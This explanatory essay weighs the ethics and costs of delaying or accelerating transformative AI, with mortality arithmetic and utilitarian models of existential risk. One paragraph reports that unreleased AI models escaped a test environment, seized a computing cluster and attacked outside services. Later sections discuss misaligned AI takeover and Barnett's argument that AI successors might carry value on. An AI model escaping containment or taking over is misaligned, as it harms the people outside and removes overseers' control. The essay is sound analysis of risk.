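# Speeding up or delaying transformative AI: the ethics and who bears the costs

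## What does it mean to speed up or delay transformative AI?

The debate over the timing of transformative AI is about how soon people should build and release AI systems powerful enough to remake society. Such systems might cure most diseases and make nearly everyone richer. They might also kill everyone or take control of the future out of human hands, and many researchers think that more time for safety work would make these outcomes less likely. But people the technology might have saved will die while that work is done. Philosophers, economists, AI developers and campaigners weigh these considerations very differently. They also sometimes differ in what they mean by "delay", which losses they attribute to it, and what kind of AI they have in mind.

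### The terms

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he listed some developments that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives the change. Another is AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. AI-based surveillance or weapons would also count if they changed society as much. Because the definition depends on the effect on society, the AI need not resemble a human mind. A system that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses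 and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

Superintelligence, the strongest form of transformative AI, is a system far better than people at nearly everything. Campaigners sometimes define it more broadly, as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a ban using that definition would take effect earlier. Many writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, between today's systems and superintelligence. Most arguments about timing are about superintelligence, because people expect the greatest benefits and dangers to come from it.

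Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, uses a slightly wider definition, under which a system is misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users "or society more broadly". A system aligned only in the narrower sense could faithfully help its developer seize power over everyone else, so that kind of alignment would not make a launch safe in every respect.

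In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of existential risk as the risk of an outcome that either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Such an outcome is called an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why extinction alone is a poor test. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction counts. A permanent world dictatorship, or a nuclear war that left a few survivors in permanent poverty, might be about as bad as extinction. And if other intelligent, feeling beings replaced humanity and lived well, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

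People alive today may see that last case differently, since they would still die. The chance of an existential catastrophe therefore differs from the chance that AI kills everyone now living, and writers on timing do not all use the same one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the chance that everyone dies, and adds that even a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

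### Delay compared with what?

A delay means that transformative AI arrives later than it otherwise would. Speeding up is a negative delay, and Bostrom treats it that way in his calculations. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away by default, so a recommended delay of "-3.7" years means launching 1.3 years from now.

A stoppage can delay transformative AI by less time than the stoppage itself lasts. If the leading company stops work for two years while a rival four months behind carries on, transformative AI comes at most four months later. If every company stops training large models but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, progress may be unusually fast when training resumes, and the companies recover some of the lost time. Governments can also cause a delay without intending to. Bostrom's examples are export restrictions on chips, taxes on data centres, and employment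 laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

### Four ways to delay

A permanent ban on transformative AI would forfeit all of its benefits instead of postponing them. Few people propose this outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long wait. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quoted one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denying that this is a ban or moratorium "in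 the usual sense". Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, comes closer to proposing a permanent ban. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes Aguirre's proposal as giving up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" for particular jobs instead. Carlsmith suspects that these tools would deliver less of what people want from AI than Aguirre hopes.

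The best-known proposal for a temporary halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

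At a slower pace, frontier work continues, but more gradually. Doing this deliberately is now called "pacing", a term that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called vague in August 2026. IFP's own version starts with thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would have reason to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. IFP points out that AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. That would still be a delay compared with the even faster progress that would have happened otherwise. Carlsmith prefers an approach like this over a single pause. He wants safety standards that apply afresh at each new level of capability, because he doubts that one long pause would solve the problem permanently.

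The last kind of delay is a wait between having a system and releasing it. Bostrom splits the time to launch into two parts,

T = T_agi + T_pause,

where T_agi is the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and T_pause is any further time its developers hold it back. Take two histories in which launch comes five years from now. In one, developers reach AGI after four years and wait a year. In the other they take five years to reach it and launch at once. The same number of people die of ordinary causes before launch, unless the mere existence of AGI changes the death rate. But in the history with the wait, safety researchers spend a year studying the real system, and Bostrom expects them to learn most at that stage. He therefore leans towards getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly, which combines speeding up with delay.

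This assumes that an unreleased system stays contained. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Delaying a release is presumably safer than going ahead with it, but people outside the company bear some of the risk even before release.

### What a delay can cost

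Delaying transformative AI would most immediately harm people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, and many more live with illness or poverty that advanced AI might relieve. It would be a mistake to attribute all those deaths to each day of delay, since that assumes AI could prevent every one of them from the day it launched.

People not yet born would also get the benefits late. If medicine and wealth run a year behind where they would have been, someone born in 2060 starts life in a slightly worse world. But it is hard to say whom this harms. Greaves notes that even trivial actions can change which people later exist, and a year's difference in the arrival of transformative AI is far from trivial, so most of the people living in 2100 after a delay might never have existed without it.

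A delay can also lower the value of the far future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's future as a curve of its value at each moment, where the area under the curve is the total value. A delay shifts the curve to the right, and how much value is lost depends on what ends the curve. Suppose humanity would enjoy 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of value in four successive periods and then die out, for a total of 10. A delay of one period would make it live through the first period twice.

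- If the end comes on a fixed date, say from an asteroid, humanity gets 1, 1, 2 and 3. The total falls to 7.
- If the end comes at a fixed stage of development, because the technology of the last period causes it, humanity gets 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The total rises to 11.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes a case where people speed up progress and bring the end forward with it, which is the reverse of the second case. It compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

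Humanity could also lose its entire future by waiting. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might happen before transformative AI arrives, and Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for the risk of existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. A halt meant to be temporary might also become permanent. But launching a misaligned system in haste could lose just as much, so people who care most about the far future have reasons both to speed up and to delay.

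### Whose interests count

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, counting everyone who will ever exist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worth it if it makes existential catastrophe less likely, because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, which in this debate usually means people already alive. Extinction is then terrible because it kills them, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

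Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch than simply adding up the interests of people now alive would, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

Rights-based views hold that some acts wrong people even when the total benefits outweigh the harms, and risking someone's life without their consent may be one of them. Aguirre makes this kind of complaint in Hardin's report, objecting that nobody developing these systems has been asking humanity "if this is OK".

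### From 2003 to the end of 2026

For two decades after Bostrom's 2003 paper, the question was largely academic. The open letter of March 2023 made it public and drew about 31,800 signatures, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Those who wanted to press on, often called accelerationists, replied the same year. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long essay on how AI would improve everyone's life (covered by Fortune, 2023). In an October manifesto, he called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people had stopped that AI from existing (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October 2025 and has collected over 134,000 signatures. In July 2026 the demand changed again. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which more than 1,300 employees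 of leading AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development. The signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as Shivam stressed in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Gold that they agreed pacing might be needed (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

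As of December 2026, AI systems are doing superhuman work in parts of software engineering, making breakthroughs in mathematics and taking over a growing share of AI research. According to IFP's August report, the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, has been doubling about every seven months. In the same report, Anthropic's models improved performance on one open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers, given a similar five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. In 2016, Karnofsky would say only that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years.

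It is less clear how much automation will speed up AI development. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no general speed-up by August. If a general speed-up does come, a six-month delay would hold back far more progress than the signatories of 2023 had in mind, and both the gain in safety and the benefits postponed could be much larger.

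## What would a year's delay cost in lives and welfare?

Any estimate of the harm from a delay has to start from the number of people who die each year anyway. StatisticsTimes' *world death and birth rate* (2025) lists UN figures of 62.4 million deaths for 2024 and 63.6 million for 2026, or about 174,000 a day. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day is close enough. The UN expects annual deaths to reach 76 million in 2037, because the world's population is growing and aging.

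The estimate also depends on what share of those deaths AI would prevent and how long after launch it would start preventing them. Both figures are much less certain than the number of deaths.

### Who dies, and of what

Chronic, noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes accounted for 74 percent of deaths in 2019, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2020). The rest came from injuries and from conditions such as infections, malnutrition and complications of birth.

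According to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed 9.5 million people in 2023, or 16 percent of everyone who died. Stroke killed 6.8 million and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million. The next largest causes were lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia (2.7 million), dementia (2.1 million), diabetes (2.0 million) and lung cancer (1.8 million). The ten leading causes together made up 54 percent of deaths.

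About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), and another 2.1 million people died between the ages of 5 and 24. So nearly nine in ten deaths happen at 25 or older. The average age at death rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025). It was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men in rich countries, and 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. Part of that gap is due to sub-Saharan Africa's younger population, so it overstates the difference in life expectancy at birth.

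People are also dying at older ages. Those aged 80 or over accounted for 17 percent of deaths in 1995 and will account for more than half by the late 2050s, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). The later AI arrives, the more its effect on the death toll will depend on whether it can treat ageing.

### Deaths that medicine can already prevent

Many of these people die of conditions that doctors elsewhere treat successfully. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) compares 137 low- and middle-income countries with 23 rich countries that have strong health systems. It covers 61 conditions, including tuberculosis, pneumonia, appendicitis, heart disease, complications of birth and road injuries, and for most of them counts only deaths before age 75. In 2016 the poorer countries had 15.6 million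 more deaths from these conditions than they would have had at the rich countries' standard, which is over a quarter of all deaths in the world that year.

Public health measures could have prevented 7.0 million of these deaths by stopping people from falling ill or getting hurt. Good health care could have prevented the other 8.6 million. Of those 8.6 million people, 3.6 million never used the health system and 5.0 million used it but got poor care.

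According to WHO, most deaths of young children are also preventable with proven, low-cost care. It lists complications of premature birth, difficult deliveries, malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia among the main causes.

A delay could cause these deaths even though diarrhoea can be treated without a superintelligence. If AI would get treatment to these patients and nothing else would, they die because of the delay, although a better-run world would have saved them years ago. If governments and charities would reach them first, the delay makes no difference to whether they survive.

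### Fifty to a hundred years of medicine in ten

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicted that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of being built. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratory experiments.

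Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Examples are the gene-editing method CRISPR and the mRNA technique behind several COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks more talent would increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI copies could pursue them at once. But he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

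If he is right, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to draw up this list. Even with a full century of progress compressed into a shorter period, reaching 95 percent for cancer would require somewhat faster progress than the trend he cites. Death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and at that pace they would fall by 64 percent in fifty years and 87 percent in a hundred.

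The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. In hindsight, discoveries that only needed someone clever to notice them are much easier to spot than those that had to wait for data or instruments, which are the ones that would hold up an AI. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he has spent more of his public effort warning about its risks. His forecast is best read as an informed guess about what happens if things go well.

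### From discovery to patient

Even a perfect drug design saves nobody until someone has tested it, approved it, made it and got it to patients.

Laboratory tests come first. Amodei points out that an experiment on cells can take days or weeks, and one on animals can take months or more. Scientists often need several rounds, each building on the last. If AI makes ideas easier to generate while experiments stay slow, scientists may have more ideas than they can test. Amodei thinks AI might eventually reduce this backlog, for instance by devising cell experiments that replace some tests on live animals.

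Trials in people are the slowest tests. In 2024 Amodei argued that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he expected about a year for other drugs that worked very well. As a rule of thumb, a trial does need only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But if a disease develops slowly, the trial can still take a long time, however well the drug works. A COVID-19 trial could count infections within months, while a trial of a drug that prevents dementia has to wait until some of the untreated people develop it.

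Amodei has since put more weight on regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European system, and warns that large numbers of AI-designed candidates would "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. He also wants them to accept more surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a change in the blood that stand in for a later illness. If regulators changed nothing, a drug that AI designed in 2030 would typically reach patients in 2037 or 2038.

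Manufacturing limits some treatments more than others. Vaccine doses are all much alike, but in CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment, technicians usually remove immune cells from each patient and reprogram them, which is far harder to do for millions of people.

The treatment then has to reach poor countries. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort. Past experience is mixed. Vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox. Effective drug combinations for HIV have existed since the mid-1990s, and deaths from HIV and AIDS fell 62 percent between 2000 and 2023. But WHO still lists them among the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries. India paid more than 50 million women to give birth in clinics and hospitals, but maternal and newborn survival did not improve, according to research that Kruk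 and colleagues cite. Many of the clinics lacked staff who could handle complications. A ten-year lag between a treatment's launch and large benefits in poor countries therefore seems quite possible, even with very capable AI.

### What existing AI could do during a halt

If developers stopped training stronger systems, people could still use today's systems and find new uses for them. These systems could plausibly help staff diagnose patients in clinics with few specialists, though a correct diagnosis does little for a patient whose clinic has no oxygen or surgeon.

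Such a system could probably do the most good for the 5.0 million people who die each year after getting poor care. If it saved one in ten of them, it would save 500,000 lives a year without any stronger AI. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, because nobody has run a trial to measure the real rate.

The loss from a halt is the benefit stronger AI would have brought, minus the benefit existing AI still delivers during the halt. If stronger AI would prevent 50 percent of deaths and existing AI, properly used, would prevent 5 percent, the loss is the 45 percent of deaths that only stronger AI would prevent.

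It's less clear how much today's systems could speed up research. The tenfold increase in discoveries that Amodei predicts depends on AI that can do nearly all of a biologist's work, including designing and running experiments. But scientists are still learning to use the systems they have, so any benefits would probably keep growing during a halt. Amodei wrote in 2026 that another year or two of progress at the established rate would probably produce powerful AI. If so, a halt now would stop development shortly before it reached the AI his forecast assumes, and it's unclear how much of the predicted increase requires that further progress.

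### One year's delay, worked through

Suppose AI could launch at the start of 2027, and a delay moves the launch to the start of 2028. Suppose also that AI prevents a fixed share of deaths, *f*, beginning *L* years after launch. Then the number of deaths due to the delay is

deaths due to delay = *f* × D(2027 + *L*),

where D is the number of people who would die in that year without AI.

If AI starts preventing deaths as soon as it launches, delaying the launch from 2027 to 2028 loses only the lives it would have saved in 2027. If it starts preventing deaths ten years after launch, the same delay loses only the lives it would have saved in 2037. StatisticsTimes lists UN projections of 64.6 million deaths worldwide in 2027 and 76.2 million in 2037.

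| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay, no lag | Lives lost, ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.5 million | 7.6 million |
| 50 percent | 32.3 million | 38.1 million |
| 90 percent | 58.2 million | 68.6 million |

The lag postpones the loss by ten years and makes it larger, because more people will be dying by then. It also changes who bears the loss, since many of those who are old or very ill in 2027 would die before the benefits arrived, with or without a year's delay.

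AI could prevent 10 percent of deaths without inventing anything, by bringing poor countries' health care closer to the standard of rich ones. Preventing 50 percent would require nearly the equivalent of eliminating all ten leading causes of death. Preventing 90 percent would require treating ageing itself, because otherwise someone saved from heart disease at 82 will die of something else fairly soon.

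The benefits would arrive gradually. Suppose AI prevents 5 percent of deaths in its first year, 10 percent in its second, and so on up to 50 percent in its tenth. A year's delay would then lower the share of deaths prevented by 5 percentage points in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. That adds up to 34.8 million additional deaths over the decade, of which 3.2 million, less than a tenth, would occur in 2027.

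All this assumes that the lag starts when AI launches. If something else determines when the benefits arrive, a delay can do less harm or none. For example, if poor countries won't have enough trained nurses to deliver a new treatment until 2037, regardless of AI, then designing it in 2031 instead of 2032 would save no more lives there. Regulators could also use the extra year to carry out reforms like Amodei's, and if that shortened the lag by six months, it would roughly halve the loss. But only reforms that wouldn't have happened otherwise count as a benefit of the delay.

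### Years of life, health and income

A count of deaths gives a newborn and a 90-year-old equal weight, and AI would at most postpone a death. If AI immediately prevented half of all deaths and each person saved lived ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing 323 million years of life, or 32 million if each lived one more year. Bostrom's 2026 model assumes a much larger gain, a rejuvenation that would let people live for many centuries.

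A delay would also prolong illness. Amodei points to hundreds of millions of people who have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and he thinks AI could help cure most mental illness. If a treatment gave 300 million people the equivalent of an extra fifth of a year of full health each year, delaying it by a year would lose the equivalent of 60 million years of full health, even if nobody died of these conditions. Amodei also expects Alzheimer's to be easier to prevent than to reverse, so people who developed it during the extra year might stay ill even after a preventive treatment arrived.

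Poor countries would lose income as well. In what Amodei calls a "dream scenario", AI helps the developing world grow by 20 percent a year. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000, would reach about $12,400 after ten years. If that growth started a year late, output per person would be about $10,300 at the same date, assuming no growth during the delay. The difference in that year is slightly more than the average person there produces in a year today.

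## Does a total utilitarian gain more from an earlier future or a safer one?

A total utilitarian counts everyone who could live in the future, as well as the tens of millions of deaths that a year's delay might cause. If AI would help humanity spread through space, there could be so many future people that even a slightly later start would prevent an enormous number of lives. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* and still concluded that total utilitarians should put safety before speed.

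### Lives lost per second

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilization could build planet-sized computers around each star that together perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. If a computer can run a mind with experiences like ours, each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second by Bostrom's rounding.

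Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his second estimate, which counts only biological humans. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then lose over ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom didn't think the exact figures mattered. He assumed that the lives would be worth living, since he thought a civilization able to settle galaxies could probably also make life at least minimally good. He also assumed that a good life counts for as much when there are trillions of others, and that it doesn't count for much less because it comes later. His figures are for a delay in settling space, and a year's delay in transformative AI would delay settlement by a full year only if nothing else held it up.

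### Why safety outweighs speed

An existential catastrophe would cost the same future lives, but all of them at once. To compare the two losses, suppose humanity's future is worth V in total, that this value accrues evenly over T years, and that the end comes on a fixed date. Each year is worth V/T, so a delay of d years loses

d × V/T,

which is a fraction d/T of the whole. If the delay also lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by Δp, it gains Δp × V in expectation. The delay is therefore worth it when, roughly,

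Δp > d/T.

V has dropped out, so the comparison is the same whether a second's delay loses 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. If T is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million years. Bostrom's figure was "over 10 million years". The exact break-even delay is a little longer than the formula gives, because a delay loses nothing if catastrophe strikes anyway. If the risk falls from 20 to 19 percent, it is about 12.3 million years.

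An encyclopedia entry also called *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar result without assuming an end date. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if much more than one part in 10 billion of the attainable value were lost each year as stars burn and galaxies recede. A decade's delay would then lose about a billionth of that value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe during that decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

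People who disagree about timing are usually arguing about a delay of one year, ten, or perhaps fifty. On these assumptions, a total utilitarian can almost ignore the value lost to a delay that short.

### If the best years come last

Value probably won't accrue evenly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose curve of humanity's value over time came up earlier, shows how much this matters. With a fixed end date, a delay of d years trades d years at the final level for d more at today's, so the loss is about

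(v_end − v_now) × d,

where v_now and v_end are the value of a year now and at the end. If humanity soon reaches a high plateau and stays there, v_end is close to the average and v_now is tiny by comparison, so the loss is again about d/T of the total.

Mammal-like species typically last about a million years. If humanity did the same, reaching the future a year earlier would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving near-term dangers. Ord thinks the latter is much easier to achieve. Speed would be worth more if humanity's final years were far more valuable than the average. If they were a thousand times as valuable, a year's advance would match a one-in-a-thousand improvement in survival. Ord thinks a trajectory this extreme is unlikely to rescue the case for speed. Delay also loses no value if it postpones humanity's end as well.

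An accelerationist could object that AI would make progress permanently faster, not just advance it once. In Ord's framework, a permanent speed-up can be worth more the longer humanity lasts, but only if it wouldn't have happened otherwise. People invented agriculture independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Similarly, if people would build transformative AI by 2038 anyway, building it in 2028 brings the faster era forward by ten years, and the formula for a ten-year advance applies.

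### If the future stays dangerous

The ten-million-year figure also depends on humanity surviving for roughly a billion years after the transition to advanced AI. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examined what happens if later centuries are also dangerous.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, gains f × v, so even eliminating it gains only one century's worth of value. The gain doesn't depend on r because when the risk is high, survivors face another century that is just as dangerous, and when it is low, there is little risk to remove.

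Safety work that reduces risk by a fixed amount looks less valuable when the risk is high. A reduction of one percentage point is worth five years of value if the risk is 20 percent per century and fifty years if it is 2 percent.

The same reasoning shortens the delay a total utilitarian should accept. Suppose the background risk of extinction is the same before and after AI arrives, and life before AI adds little value compared with life after it. Then the longest delay worth accepting to gain one percentage point of safety at launch depends on that background risk roughly as follows.

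| Background risk per century | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | about 5 years |
| 2 percent | about 50 years |
| 0.2 percent | about 500 years |
| 0.00001 percent | about 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure thus requires a later risk of about one in ten million per century. If that risk is 20 percent per century, the acceptable delay is of the same order as the delays people argue about. This result assumes that people face the background risk while they wait. If the danger started only at launch, postponing the launch would postpone the danger too, and a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing from the delay.

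Cutting this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but mainly if they are also safe. Thorstad considers a 10 percent relative cut, for instance from 20 percent to 18. If the value of a century grows with the cube of elapsed time, as it might for a civilization expanding through space in every direction, that cut is worth 60.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 percent per century and about 75 million when it is 0.2 percent.

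Someone who thinks the risk is high today can still justify Bostrom's conclusion by arguing that the risk will soon fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and it supports the conclusion only if the risk falls quickly. He compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

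If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth 16 centuries. (The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160, but the table and formula in *High risk, low reward* give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they give little detail about how this would happen or how it would reduce risk enough. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Ord thinks are a very small part of the danger. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars.

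But he leaves out the possibility that advanced AI itself might end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. A single well-aligned system might, for example, prevent wars and engineered pandemics indefinitely. This possibility is a large part of why people think transformative AI could secure a long future, so his objection is much weaker against launching an aligned AI than against, say, a treaty on biological weapons.

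*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that superintelligence is mostly a danger people go through once, and if they survive it, that risk may be over. The reply also objects to assuming a known, constant rate of extinction. A constant 0.1 percent a year would mean a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years, and nobody knows enough to be that confident.

Its author puts the chance that something will make humanity safe for the very long term at 5 or 10 percent, and admits that this is only a personal judgment. A 5 percent chance of a billion-year future gives an expected future of at least 50 million years. One percentage point of safety would then be worth a delay of about 500,000 years, leaving aside other dangers during the wait. It would be worth less than a century only if the chance of lasting safety were below about one in 100,000. Thorstad's argument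 shows that the case for safety depends on some real chance of a long and safe future, but that chance can be fairly small.

### When speed reduces risk

The better utilitarian argument for haste is about the other things that could destroy humanity while it waits. If an aligned superintelligence would put an end to those dangers, launching it earlier means fewer years of exposure to them. Let h be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI, and let s be the amount by which another year of safety work lowers the risk at launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile when, roughly,

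s > h + 1/T.

If h is 0.1 percent a year, as Carlsmith has it, and the future lasts a billion years, then h is a million times larger than 1/T. The lost time then hardly matters, and the decision depends on how one kind of risk compares with another.

If launching now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If ten years of work would lower the risk from AI to 8 percent, that chance rises to 91.1 percent, even after allowing for other dangers during that time. If the work would lower the risk only to 9.5 percent, the chance falls to 89.6 percent, and launching now is safer. A ten-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.9 percentage points to break even.

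A total utilitarian who puts safety first should delay AI only while each further year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in other risks to humanity. If researchers solve the easier safety problems first, delay might stop being worthwhile after a few years or decades, possibly long before the risk from AI reaches zero.

Natural disasters alone give little reason to hurry. Ord puts the risk from them at about one in 10,000 for the coming century, so a ten-year delay would add about one in 100,000. An essay by Ord for Forethought makes this point against the idea that faster progress would protect humanity. There isn't much natural risk to remove, and progress seems to be creating larger risks of its own. The case for haste therefore rests on dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and on AI making them less likely. If AI instead made it easier to design a pathogen,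 an earlier launch could increase the danger. (Aschenbrenner and Trammell work out a related argument in a model of economic growth.)

The delay also has to make AI safer, and it might not. If careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the risk at launch could rise. A pause might also never end. If it lowers the risk from AI by 2 percentage points but has a 3 percent chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause would lose nearly all of the future's value, it makes things worse.

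### Would AI successors carry the value on?

The calculations so far assume that an AI takeover would leave nothing of value behind, like an asteroid strike that kills everyone. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach that counts misaligned AI takeover among "roughly zero-value futures". The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a utilitarian can't simply assume this.

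Unlike the asteroid, an AI takeover would leave behind AIs that could build a civilization. They might settle the galaxy, and if their lives can go well or badly, an impartial utilitarian must count their welfare as much as ours. Barnett compares this to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people killed, but that is a harm to people now alive, and delay harms people now alive too. The astronomical stakes come from the loss of all later value, which a takeover might not cause.

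Barnett therefore suspects that much of the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species itself, which utilitarians aren't supposed to have. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for instance if AIs would feel nothing or if misaligned ones would cause immense suffering. But he complains that people who favour delay seldom make that case in detail.

How much would this change the trade? Let k be the value of the future after a misaligned takeover, as a fraction of its value if humans and aligned AI remain in charge. Preventing a takeover then saves only (1 − k) of the future's value, and delay is worthwhile when

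Δp × (1 − k) > d/T.

If k is 0.5 and the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point is worth a delay of five million years instead of ten. Even if k is 0.99, it is worth 100,000 years. So AI successors would have to do about as well as we would on average, or better, to reverse Bostrom's conclusion. Barnett finds that plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it. He thinks nobody knows whether k is above or below one, and that people should therefore suspend judgment about the far future and look at the effects on those now alive. He thinks those effects favour speeding up.

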